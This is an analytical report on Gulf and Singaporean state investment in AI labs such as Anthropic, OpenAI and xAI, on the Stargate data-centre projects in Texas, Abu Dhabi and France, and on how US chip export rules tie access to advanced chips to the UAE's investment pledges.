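- In November Anthropic raises about $107bn, private placement included, at a valuation of about $1.5tn. The fund's share falls to 0.46%, worth about $6.8bn at the offer price of $83.
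- The first day's trading ends at $97.17, and the holding is worth about $8bn.

The hypothetical fund's percentage stake has fallen by an eighth, while its investment has quadrupled in value. This calculation ignores shares that Anthropic issued for other reasons, such as employee pay, so a real holding would have grown somewhat less. GIC's results suggest that the method is about right. Chong's *'IPO and beyond'* cites Bloomberg's report that GIC spent a little over $4.5bn on a holding worth about $15bn at the offer price. That is 3.3 times the cost, compared with 3.4 times for the hypothetical fund.

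The same steps show how much the date of purchase matters.

| Purchase | Valuation with new money | Value of $1bn at the first close | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183bn | $7.7bn | $6.7bn |
| February 2026 | $380bn | $4.0bn | $3.0bn |
| May 2026 | $965bn | $1.7bn | $0.7bn |
| Listing, November 2026 | About $1.5tn | $1.2bn | $0.2bn |

MGX's spokesperson put its paper gain at about $20bn at that close. To gain that much from the February round alone, MGX would have needed to invest about $6.7bn, 1.5 times what GIC spent over three rounds. The May purchase and the listing can't account for much of the difference, since $2bn invested in May earned about $1.4bn. So much of the gain almost certainly comes from shares that MGX bought before February. Varghese confirms that MGX already held some by then but gives no date or price.

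MGX's spokesperson told Bloomberg that investing across several rounds had helped the firm keep an attractive average entry valuation. But each purchase in 2026 was at a higher price than the last and raised the average, so the average can only have stayed attractive because MGX invested early.

Court filings record an early Abu Dhabi purchase. In March 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares to pay creditors, and the largest buyer, at about $500m, was ATIC Third International Investment, a Mubadala company. Anthropic received no money from the sale because the seller was an existing shareholder. Chong cites a Financial Times estimate that Menlo Ventures, which invested about $1bn from 2023 onwards, would hold about $21bn at the listing. If Mubadala's $500m grew by the same multiple, it would be worth about $10bn. It is not public whether Mubadala kept the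 shares, sold them or passed them to MGX, so it is unclear whether the $20bn includes them.

All of the $20bn gain is unrealised, and MGX would have to sell at that price to collect it. A gain of that size implies a holding of at least 206m shares, so the share price's fall to about $88.90 the next day cut the gain by at least $1.7bn.

### Why Anthropic's prospectus does not list MGX

A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus with a table listing anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, its directors and top executives, however little they own, and anyone selling shares in the offering. Asianet Newsable found that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, were the only significant shareholders Anthropic disclosed. Funds that held less than 5% and were not selling do not appear in the table.

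Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the 9,410 shares held by Christopher Liddell, an Anthropic director, which were worth about $900,000 at the first close. It does not list MGX, which has more than 20,000 times as many. Toyo Keizai's *評価額は約1兆5000億ドル､アンソロピックのIPOで莫大な利益を得る投資家の横顔*, a Japanese version of a Bloomberg article, found only one of the private investment firms behind Anthropic, Spark Capital, in the filing. Spark is probably listed because one of its partners sits on Anthropic's board. Bloomberg estimated the other firms' stakes or took them from unnamed people.

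MGX's absence from Anthropic's table puts a ceiling on its stake. Before the listing, Dario Amodei's 240.6m shares were 3.6% of Anthropic's Class A stock, the ordinary voting kind, so the class had about 6.6bn shares. Five per cent of that is about 330m shares, worth $32bn at the first close. If MGX's shares are Class A, it held fewer than that when Anthropic drew up the table. Its gain implies that it held at least 206m shares, worth $20bn. The stake was therefore probably worth between $20bn and $32bn at the first close, plus whatever MGX bought in the offering. That is between 1.1% and 1.8% of Anthropic, counting shares still to be issued. Jiemian's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) reports MGX's claim to be among the largest institutional investors, excluding the founders and strategic shareholders, and a stake of that size supports the claim.

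A 5% disclosure threshold made sense when companies were smaller. At Anthropic's size, a foreign government could own $30bn of the company without being named in the document meant to tell the public who owns it. Disclosure may improve now that the shares trade publicly. Large investment managers that operate in the American market must publish their US-listed holdings every quarter, and Mubadala already does. The filings for the end of December are due in mid-February 2027. Whether they include MGX's Anthropic shares depends on how MGX holds and manages them.

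### Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore

Abu Dhabi has company among state investors. These are the stakes for which there is a public record, with Abu Dhabi's two investors first.

| Investor | State | Lab and date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as above | Not public |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Council | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic, date not reported | Not public |
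| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, September 2025 and February 2026; xAI, January 2026 | Not public |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI, January 2026 round | $3bn |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic, September 2025, February and May 2026 | More than $4.5bn |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic, May 2026 | Not public |

The National describes the Abu Dhabi Investment Council as one of Anthropic's major backers but gives no figure. The Council joined the Mubadala group in 2018 and invests for the same government as MGX, so MGX's stake alone understates Abu Dhabi's holding in Anthropic.

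Qatar's sovereign fund first invested in Anthropic when the lab raised $13bn at a valuation of $183bn, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that the fund sees large language models as infrastructure on which other companies will build, like mobile networks. The Daily Star's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, now valued at $380 billion* reported that the fund invested again five months later. xAI also listed the fund, alongside MGX, as an investor in the January round. If the fund put even $500m into Anthropic in September 2025 and kept the stake, it would have been worth nearly $4bn at the first close.

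Saudi Arabia invested through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Humain announced in February 2026 that it had put $3bn into xAI's January round, 15% of the money raised, and that its xAI shares had since become SpaceX shares. The other Gulf investors in the table have not published what they paid. Like G42, Humain builds data centres and sells AI services, so it may want xAI as a customer or supplier as well as an investment.

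Singapore's GIC has been the most open about its reasons. GIC (2026) described its February purchase as part of a "lifecycle" approach, which means buying in successive rounds as a company grows. It intends to keep its shares now that Anthropic is public. GIC executive Chris Emanuel wrote that the fund had also helped with Anthropic's AI infrastructure, introduced its managers to business leaders and helped it expand abroad. GIC has also invested in Ode, a company that helps businesses adopt Anthropic's technology.

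GIC's stake was about 1% of Anthropic at the offer price. Amazon and Alphabet expected to hold about 14.7% and 13.7% after the listing, each several times the combined stake of MGX and GIC.

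## Joint data-centre projects in the United States, Abu Dhabi and France

A state that buys shares in a lab gets a claim on the lab's future earnings. If it funds a data centre, what it gets depends on which part it pays for, because different companies may own the building, the chips and the right to use the chips. Abu Dhabi has funded different parts of data-centre projects in the United States, at home and in France.

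### Stargate in the United States

OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is on a campus run by the developer Lancium. The builder Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment fund Primary Digital Infrastructure formed a $3.4bn venture to put up the first buildings, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project*. JPMorgan lent $2.3bn, then led a $7.1bn loan for six more buildings. CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project* puts the whole development at $15bn. Oracle has leased the site for 15 years and rents the chips to OpenAI, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

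Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and estimates that the site has cost $31.2bn, including chips and other computing equipment. The venture's $15bn is about half of that, so this equipment probably accounts for most of the rest.

The chain is this long because banks will lend against a building if an established company such as Oracle has promised 15 years of rent, and OpenAI was not established enough. Lenders refused to back OpenAI when it tried to build its own data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which relays a report in The Information. Oracle now carries much of the risk that OpenAI can't pay. In November 2026 Oracle raised $20bn, half in stock and half in debt, and then declared its OpenAI contract fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says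 OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that would invest $500bn over four years, with SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and Abu Dhabi's MGX as its first shareholders. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. The only role announced for MGX was to supply money. TBPN Digest's *Inside Stargate* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg report, lists planned contributions of $19bn each from OpenAI and SoftBank and $7bn each from Oracle and MGX. MGX would have provided 13% of the $52bn total, and the company would have borrowed the rest of what it needed.

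That company seems never to have built anything. The Decoder reported that more than a year after the announcement, it had no staff and was developing no sites because the partners couldn't agree on who was responsible for what. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has "in practice" abandoned the venture and now calls Stargate an umbrella for its compute strategy. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

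Two-party contracts replaced the venture. Oracle and OpenAI agreed on a further 4.5 GW of capacity and share cost overruns and savings. In Milam County, Texas, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy develops and owns the site, while OpenAI controls the design and signs a long lease. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted seven American sites with more than 9 GW planned, of which only Abilene was running (*OpenAI Stargate*, 2026). Four months later, OpenAI leased a single 10 GW campus from SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

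The press accounts of the break-up concern the other three partners, and it is unclear whether MGX contributed its $7bn or what it would own if it did. Published records indicate that banks, private funds and Oracle paid for most of Abilene. The American Stargate project is therefore weak evidence that frontier data centres need state money, at least while Oracle can still borrow.

### Who does what at Stargate UAE

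In Abu Dhabi, a state-linked company does most of what Oracle and the private funds do in Texas. Stargate UAE, the 1 GW cluster, is the first phase of the 5 GW campus, and its first 200 MW are due in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reports that G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank signed a memorandum of understanding for the project. Such memoranda usually record intentions without committing anyone to spend money.

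The table compares the two sites.

| Part | Abilene, Texas | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Private venture led by Crusoe and Blue Owl, on Lancium's campus | G42, probably through its data-centre company Khazna |
| Electricity | Gas plant on site, and the Texas grid | Nuclear, solar and gas, planned by state-backed utilities |
| Chips | Oracle | Probably G42 |
| Running the machines | Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle |
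| Main user | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Money | Bank loans, private funds, Oracle | G42, with any lenders undisclosed |

The entries for the UAE are less certain. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the campus as reportedly owned and funded by G42, with American firms supplying and running the AI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* rates G42 as the likely owner of the chips. Cisco provides networking and security equipment. SoftBank's role is the hardest to identify.

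The UAE owns the machines but cannot use them freely. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and both governments are working on the identity checks for customers. Emirati ministries and companies use the computing as clients. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), published on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, quotes Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, promising that every government agency and commercial institution in the country will be able to connect to the platform.

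Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the deal included a subscription to ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid service, for everyone in the UAE. But OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which could mean little more than making it available.

### Status in December 2026

When Epoch AI updated its entry on 23 November 2026, it still listed the cluster's working capacity as zero and projected that the first two buildings would start up around 1 December, adding 200 MW. This projection is less reliable than it looks because the latest satellite image behind it dates from November 2025, before the war with Iran began. Epoch AI compared the half-finished buildings in the image with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was running more than a year late.

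People with an interest in the project were more confident. *Delivering on Promises* (2026), a report by the U.S.-UAE Business Council, a trade group, described the first 200 MW as nearing completion and named Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies interested in capacity. G42 told Reuters in September that work was going as planned. According to EconoTimes, however, in late October it had still given no date within 2026 for the first 200 MW.

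The UAE Embassy gives a larger figure of 500 MW online in 2026. This covers the whole campus, so it might include buildings for tenants other than OpenAI, but the Business Council reported only 200 MW for the same campus. The lower figure is safer, though only weeks remained for even that capacity to come online.

The pace of construction in Abu Dhabi has not been unusual so far. At Abilene, builders began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first building was running 16 months later. In Abu Dhabi, clearing began in June 2025. If two buildings start running there in December 2026, they will have taken 18 months, a period that included a war. Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028.

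### Thirty billion dollars or ten

Estimates of Stargate UAE's cost range from $8bn to $37.9bn. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30bn for the 1 GW cluster. Epoch AI estimates $37.9bn for the full gigawatt and $7.6bn for the first 200 MW. The low end of the range comes from an unnamed source who told Axios in May 2025 that the UAE, through G42, expected to spend $8bn to $10bn in the Gulf and about as much again in the United States.

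The $10bn figure probably covers only part of the cost, since Bernstein's analysts put the buildings and electrical plant alone at $15bn for a gigawatt of AI data centre. Axios described the $10bn as Emirati outlay, and owners of large buildings rarely pay the full cost in cash. If G42 put in $10bn and borrowed the other $20bn, both reports would be right. The $10bn might instead cover only the first 200 MW, for which Epoch AI's figure is $7.6bn.

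Chavez's own estimate falls in between, at about $14.4bn. His total is probably so low because he expected the 1 GW phase to hold around 100,000 chips, far too few to fill it.

### The power sum

One hundred thousand chips match the first 200 MW, not the full gigawatt, which would take about half a million. A chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with its share of the processors and switches in the same rack, draws a little under 2 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw roughly 196 MW. Epoch AI puts a building in Abilene with 50,000 similar chips at 103 MW, which would be 206 MW for 100,000.

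Cooling and electrical losses add perhaps a fifth to the first phase's 200 MW, bringing the total to around 235 MW. Running continuously, the first phase would use about 2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. All the data centres in the UAE used about 3 TWh in 2025, out of national consumption of 173 TWh, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), an opinion article by the adviser Andrea Zanon. The first phase would therefore raise the country's data-centre consumption by two-thirds but its total consumption by only about 1%. Zanon calculates that one gigawatt at full load would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres use now, and that the full 5 GW would use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current consumption.

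State-backed companies are building power plants for data centres in Abu Dhabi. Masdar, an Abu Dhabi renewable energy company, and the state utility Ewec have financed a $6.1bn project with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries, due in 2027. It needs that many panels to deliver a constant 1 GW because they must also charge the batteries by day. Full batteries can supply 1 GW for 19 hours. Ewec and the energy company Taqa are also building a 1 GW gas plant for data centres at Al Dhafra, financed at $980m. Together, the two projects would supply about 40% of the power needed by a 5 GW campus.

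Zanon thinks the UAE's real advantage is coordination, since state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the lines and much of the demand together. In the United States, some 2,300 GW of projects are waiting for grid connections. The wait is less of a problem for the largest data-centre builders, who can avoid it by generating their own power. At least three of the seven American Stargate sites will burn gas in their own plants. This costs more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. One drawback of Emirati power for American tenants is that the UAE does not let companies sign their own contracts for clean electricity.

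### The war and the redesign

In April 2026, a month after the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). In October, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if fighting resumed.

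On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising the 5 GW plan. Its six anonymous sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground, and two sources said the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be stored inside mountains. Three sources said the design included interceptors and jamming equipment. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

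None of this has been officially confirmed, and G42 said only that the project's details were under continuous review. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) reported that Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, told a conference in Abu Dhabi in November that data centres need protection "from the first design drawing", extending to substations, cable routes and subsea links. His remarks are consistent with the Reuters account but do not mention dispersal or tunnels.

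The first phase is to stay at its current site, beside an air base that Iran has attacked, with some added protection against air attack. G42 has already spent money on this phase, and it is the part of the project that OpenAI will use first.

Splitting the campus across several sites would cost more even if no missile ever hit it. Each additional site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, which gives up some of the savings from putting many tenants on shared power. The effect on performance depends on what the chips are used for. A large training run works best with its chips close together because they exchange data constantly. Answering users' questions requires much less data exchange, so smaller sites can do it well. Splitting the campus would therefore do limited harm if it mainly serves customers between Europe and Asia, as G42 advertises, but more if a lab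 wanted to train a frontier model there.

Just Security used a model of data-centre economics to estimate how the war affects returns. Before the war, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100 MW data centre, against 24 in the United States. Just Security assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost per year. On these assumptions, a data centre in the UAE earns less than one in the United States. For a gigawatt at Bernstein's prices, the extra construction would come to $1.5bn and the insurance to about $235m a year, both modest beside a total of $47bn. The delay is the larger problem, since connection in the UAE would take four months longer than in the United States, instead of two months less.

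A government can choose to accept a lower return, but it can't force private tenants to do the same. Amazon's long outage may influence those tenants more than any model does.

### The matching promise

The UAE has promised to match its campus with data centres in the United States, but accounts of the promise differ. According to the White House, the American sites will match the campus in size, and the UAE may "invest in, build or finance" them. Axios reported that the match is in dollars, with every dollar the UAE invests in the Abu Dhabi project matched by another for AI infrastructure in the United States, including American Stargate.

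If G42 spent $10bn of its own money on a 1 GW cluster and borrowed another $20bn, the dollar rule would require the UAE to invest $10bn in the United States. The size rule would require it to build or help finance a gigawatt of data centres there, which would cost $30bn to $50bn in total. Microsoft's or Oracle's chips in Abu Dhabi might raise the obligation under the size rule, because they make the data centres there larger, but not under the dollar rule.

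Later statements haven't settled which rule applies. In October 2025 an American official said that Washington had licensed chips for projects in the UAE after the Emiratis made concrete plans for "a reciprocal amount" of investment, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). The phrase suggests matching by dollar value. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to "matching investments". Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), gives no ratio, deadline or penalty.

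Washington's only visible means of enforcing the UAE's commitments has been the supply of chips. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved chip sales in 2025 only after pressing the UAE to honour its pledges. Approved Emirati companies can now buy chips without individual licences until about April 2027, so Washington can't hold back a shipment to speed up an investment, though it could refuse to renew the arrangement.

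It is also hard to tell which investments count, because the US government has published no list of qualifying projects. The U.S.-UAE Business Council (2025) reported that Abu Dhabi's state holding company ADQ and the American firm Energy Capital Partners plan to invest more than $25bn in power for American data centres and other industrial users. Power plants help data centres get built, but it is unclear whether investment in them counts.

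### Aligned Data Centers

The purchase of Aligned is the largest candidate. MGX and its partners have completed it and committed another $5bn to expand the business, according to Varghese. The $40bn price went to Aligned's previous owners, so only the $5bn pays for new construction. At Bernstein's figure of $15bn per gigawatt for land, buildings and plant, that would cover about a third of a gigawatt, or more if Aligned borrows against it.

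On an ordinary reading of "invest in", buying existing sites satisfies the matching promise. A company worth $40bn must have far more than 200 MW of data centres, so the UAE could already claim to have matched the first phase in Abu Dhabi several times over without any new construction. But the Americans who wanted the promise presumably meant new sites.

MGX's position at Aligned differs from G42's in Abu Dhabi. Aligned rents out buildings with power and cooling, and its tenants normally install their own chips and decide what to run on them. MGX therefore has no say over the computing, but it owns assets that last for decades, whereas the tenants' chips lose their value in a few years. It earns rent whichever lab does best, as long as somebody still wants the space.

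### The French campus and Europe's gigafactories

In France, the host state and the lab both own part of the project. MGX, the state bank Bpifrance and the lab Mistral have announced plans for up to 3 GW of computing capacity through a venture called Campus AI. Varghese reports that Mistral will get priority access, so when compute is scarce it can train its models while other customers wait. The host state also owns part of the Abu Dhabi project, but the published terms there give OpenAI, the main user, no share in the buildings.

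The partners plan to build up to 3 GW. At Huang's figure of $50bn per gigawatt, the full 3 GW would cost $150bn, three times MGX's entire fund, so they will have to bring in lenders or other investors, or build much less.

Just Security interprets MGX's investment in France, along with a similar Saudi investment in French quantum computing, as a sign that Gulf states want technological options outside the American and Chinese systems. But MGX might have invested simply because it thought European governments would pay for AI hosted in Europe.

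The European Union is also planning publicly backed sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026 that Europe plans seven of them for about €30bn. Under the Commission's original 2025 scheme, groups of companies would build and run the sites, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and the EU and national governments would cover part of the cost. A site of that size would be about equal to the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

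€30bn looks like too little for seven sites of the size first planned. It comes to about €4.3bn each, while Epoch AI's estimate for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi is $7.6bn. Either the sites will be smaller or companies will have to add a good deal of their own money. At full size, all seven would hold about 700,000 chips, compared with roughly half a million in the single gigawatt that G42 is building for OpenAI. The Commission intends the European sites for European companies and researchers, whereas the Abu Dhabi campus is reserved for American cloud companies and others that Washington approves.

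## How access to American chips was tied to investment

The US government can decide who uses a data centre in Abu Dhabi because it controls the export of the chips inside. The UAE promised to invest in the United States in return for chips, so that promise also depends on US export controls. It is less clear how firmly chip access is tied to the investment, because officials describe a bargain but the export rules contain no investment target.

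### What a chip licence controls

The Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on commercial exports, also cover some goods that never pass through the United States. In January 2025 BIS extended them to advanced AI chips made anywhere in the world, provided the chips have a sufficient link to American technology, according to the law firm Covington (2026). BIS can therefore control Nvidia chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

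Suppose a server company wants to sell 1,000 of these chips to a buyer in Abu Dhabi. It works through the rules in roughly this order:

1. It finds the product's code. Advanced chips come under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Within each code, the letter "a" marks the most powerful kind, which labs use to train frontier models.
2. It looks up the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, with close partners in the A groups and countries of concern in the D groups. D:4 is for missile technology, and D:5 is for countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.
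3. It checks the buyer, everyone who will use the chips and what they will use them for. Some buyers and uses require a licence in any country. A Chinese company's subsidiary needs one even in a friendly country, as BIS confirmed in guidance covered by Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
4. If the sale needs a licence and no exception applies, the company applies to BIS, which can approve, refuse or attach conditions.

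These controls still apply after delivery. They cover sending the chips on to another country and transferring them between companies in the same country, so an Emirati owner may need American permission to sell its used chips. Licence conditions can add further duties. When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, it required both to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor them, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

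BIS's strongest leverage over an operator is its power to block future chip shipments. Builders fill a large campus in phases, and its chips soon need replacing, so an operator that breaks BIS's conditions risks being left with land, power and buildings but no new chips.

### From a missile list to a bargain

The UAE has needed licences for advanced American chips since 17 November 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, issued that October, took effect. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in one of two groups of close partners. The requirement applied to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). It applied to the UAE because BIS had placed the country in D:4, a group that concerns missile technology.

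G42 particularly worried Washington because it used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and owned a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It gave up both in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* (2026). Microsoft has since acquired a $1.5bn stake in G42 and a board seat. The Russian technology site ServerNews reports that, while preparing the Microsoft deal, G42 is thought to have agreed with the US administration to stop working with China altogether in return for advanced chips and AI technology.

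That account is second-hand, but later events fit it. American suspicion of G42 continued after it broke with China. The chipmaker Cerebras had to satisfy US regulators about its close financial ties to G42 and postponed its stock-market listing, ServerNews adds. The break also did not extend to all of Abu Dhabi. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM (2026) that two Abu Dhabi funds, Mubadala and Adia, still invest in China.

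In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control chip exports worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers and destinations. It also placed the first controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for some of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

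On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told BIS staff not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) cites protests from industry and from American allies. BIS went on enforcing the 2023 requirement for countries in D:4, so the UAE was still restricted. But the withdrawal ended the prospect of a published scheme that would have let every government know what to expect. After that, the chips a country in the UAE's position received depended much more on what it could negotiate.

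The UAE reached its framework agreement with Washington the same month. According to The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports*, the agreement ties chip shipments to the UAE's promise of matching investment. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported a preliminary allowance of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through at least 2027 and perhaps 2030. At roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, filling the 5 GW campus would take about five years' allowance.

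The first licences were much smaller and went to American companies with projects in the UAE. In October 2025 BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for these companies, including Oracle, NDTV reported, citing Bloomberg. Digital Watch noted in *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* (2025) that the Emirati company G42 was not yet among the approved buyers. These licences are the best evidence that access to chips was tied to investment, because by the American official's account they came only after the UAE had made its investment plans.

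G42 received approval six weeks later, on 19 November, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised it and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips. Including their share of the other processors in the rack, that many chips draw a little under 70 MW, about a third of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. The 35,000 chips are 7% of the reported yearly allowance. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, described the approvals as part of a broader "Compute Diplomacy" in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026).

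### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026 BIS gave the UAE's main buyers a standing exemption in place of individual licences. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July and appeared four days later in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

BIS removed the UAE from groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 and added it to A:5, the list of the United States' closest partners in export control. Sellers to A:5 countries can use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization to ship many controlled goods without a licence, including military items and equipment for oil production and civil nuclear power.

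The move to A:5 alone would also have ended the licence requirement for chips, because BIS does not enforce its general chip requirement against A:5 countries. BIS therefore wrote a separate requirement for the UAE, under which a seller still needs a licence unless the final recipient and every end user in the country are on an approved list. The rule gives wider exceptions only to recipients that BIS has approved, so Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects some newspaper reports that the UAE could now buy advanced hardware without licences.

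| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? | STA for other controlled goods? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud arm Core42 | No | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | Yes | None |
| MGX | Yes, with a promise of favourable review | No | None |
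| Everyone else, including state-owned companies | Yes | No | None |

The rule sets no limit on quantity, so until April 2027 G42 can import as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. The rule includes neither the reported figure of 500,000 chips a year nor G42's earlier cap of 35,000.

Most of the eight American firms on the approved list are the largest builders and users of data centres. MGX's stakes in American labs do not explain the list, since it has backed Anthropic, which is not on it, as well as OpenAI and xAI, which are.

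In the rule's introduction, BIS says it "intends to favorably review" licence applications that involve MGX and concern semiconductors and servers for the UAE. This statement is not in the regulation itself, so it gives MGX no legal right to a licence. BIS does not explain why it singles out MGX, but the statement is the closest the document comes to linking chips with the fund, which buys shares in American AI companies.

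Among its reasons for the rule, BIS cites in the introduction the UAE's part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. It also puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1tn. The deals announced so far had come to only a small part of the UAE's $1.4tn pledge, so the figure probably refers to the pledge itself, and BIS seems to be counting promised investment.

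The regulation, by contrast, does not mention investment. When another company in the UAE asks to join the list, BIS considers American national security and foreign policy interests, including whether the company can follow the rules and has done so in the past. So G42 would not be breaking export law if the UAE fell behind on its investments.

### Four buyers

An Emirati ministry can buy 1,000 GB300 chips for its own data centre without a licence. It can buy them through a local dealer, because only the final recipient and the end users have to be on the list. BIS's approval of government agencies does not cover their contractors, so the seller needs a licence if the ministry hands the chips to an unlisted company to use on its behalf. The seller does not need one if the ministry hires G42 or Microsoft, because BIS has approved both.

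*G42.* G42 needs no licence for the same order if the chips arrive before 6 April 2027. Its approval is narrower than an American company's, because every subsidiary of the eight American firms qualifies automatically, while G42's entry covers only G42 and one named cloud subsidiary. Core42 has a separate entry. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is not named. That may not matter if Khazna only provides the building, but a seller would probably want a licence before delivering chips that Khazna would own.

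A state-owned Emirati bank needs a licence for American chips, because BIS's approval of government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations. The bank can wait for a licence, which took months for earlier projects, or ask BIS to add it to the approved list. It would be easiest to rent computing time from G42 or an American cloud company, because BIS has long treated renting as a service and not as an export of the chip. The bank's position is less clear if G42 reserves whole servers for it, since BIS might then consider the bank an end user. The rule therefore pushes Emirati companies to rent from G42 and the American cloud companies, which benefits those providers.

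Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary needs no licence and faces no deadline. It can also use STA to import security equipment for its sites, such as thermal cameras. A smaller American cloud company that is not among the eight has to apply for a licence.

All four must also pass the checks in Part 744 of the regulations, which covers forbidden users and uses. BIS states that being on the approved list does not override these checks, a point that became more important in November.

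### April 2027

G42's exemption ends on 6 April, exactly 270 days after the rule took effect. The Federal Register gives that date both times it mentions one, and its text takes precedence. The lawyers Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, instead give 10 April, nine calendar months after the rule took effect.

In the introduction, BIS writes that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April, they must apply to keep their status. But the regulation does not mention nationality, and it ends the exemption automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. On a strict reading, G42 would need BIS to act before the deadline even if it had become a U.S. company.

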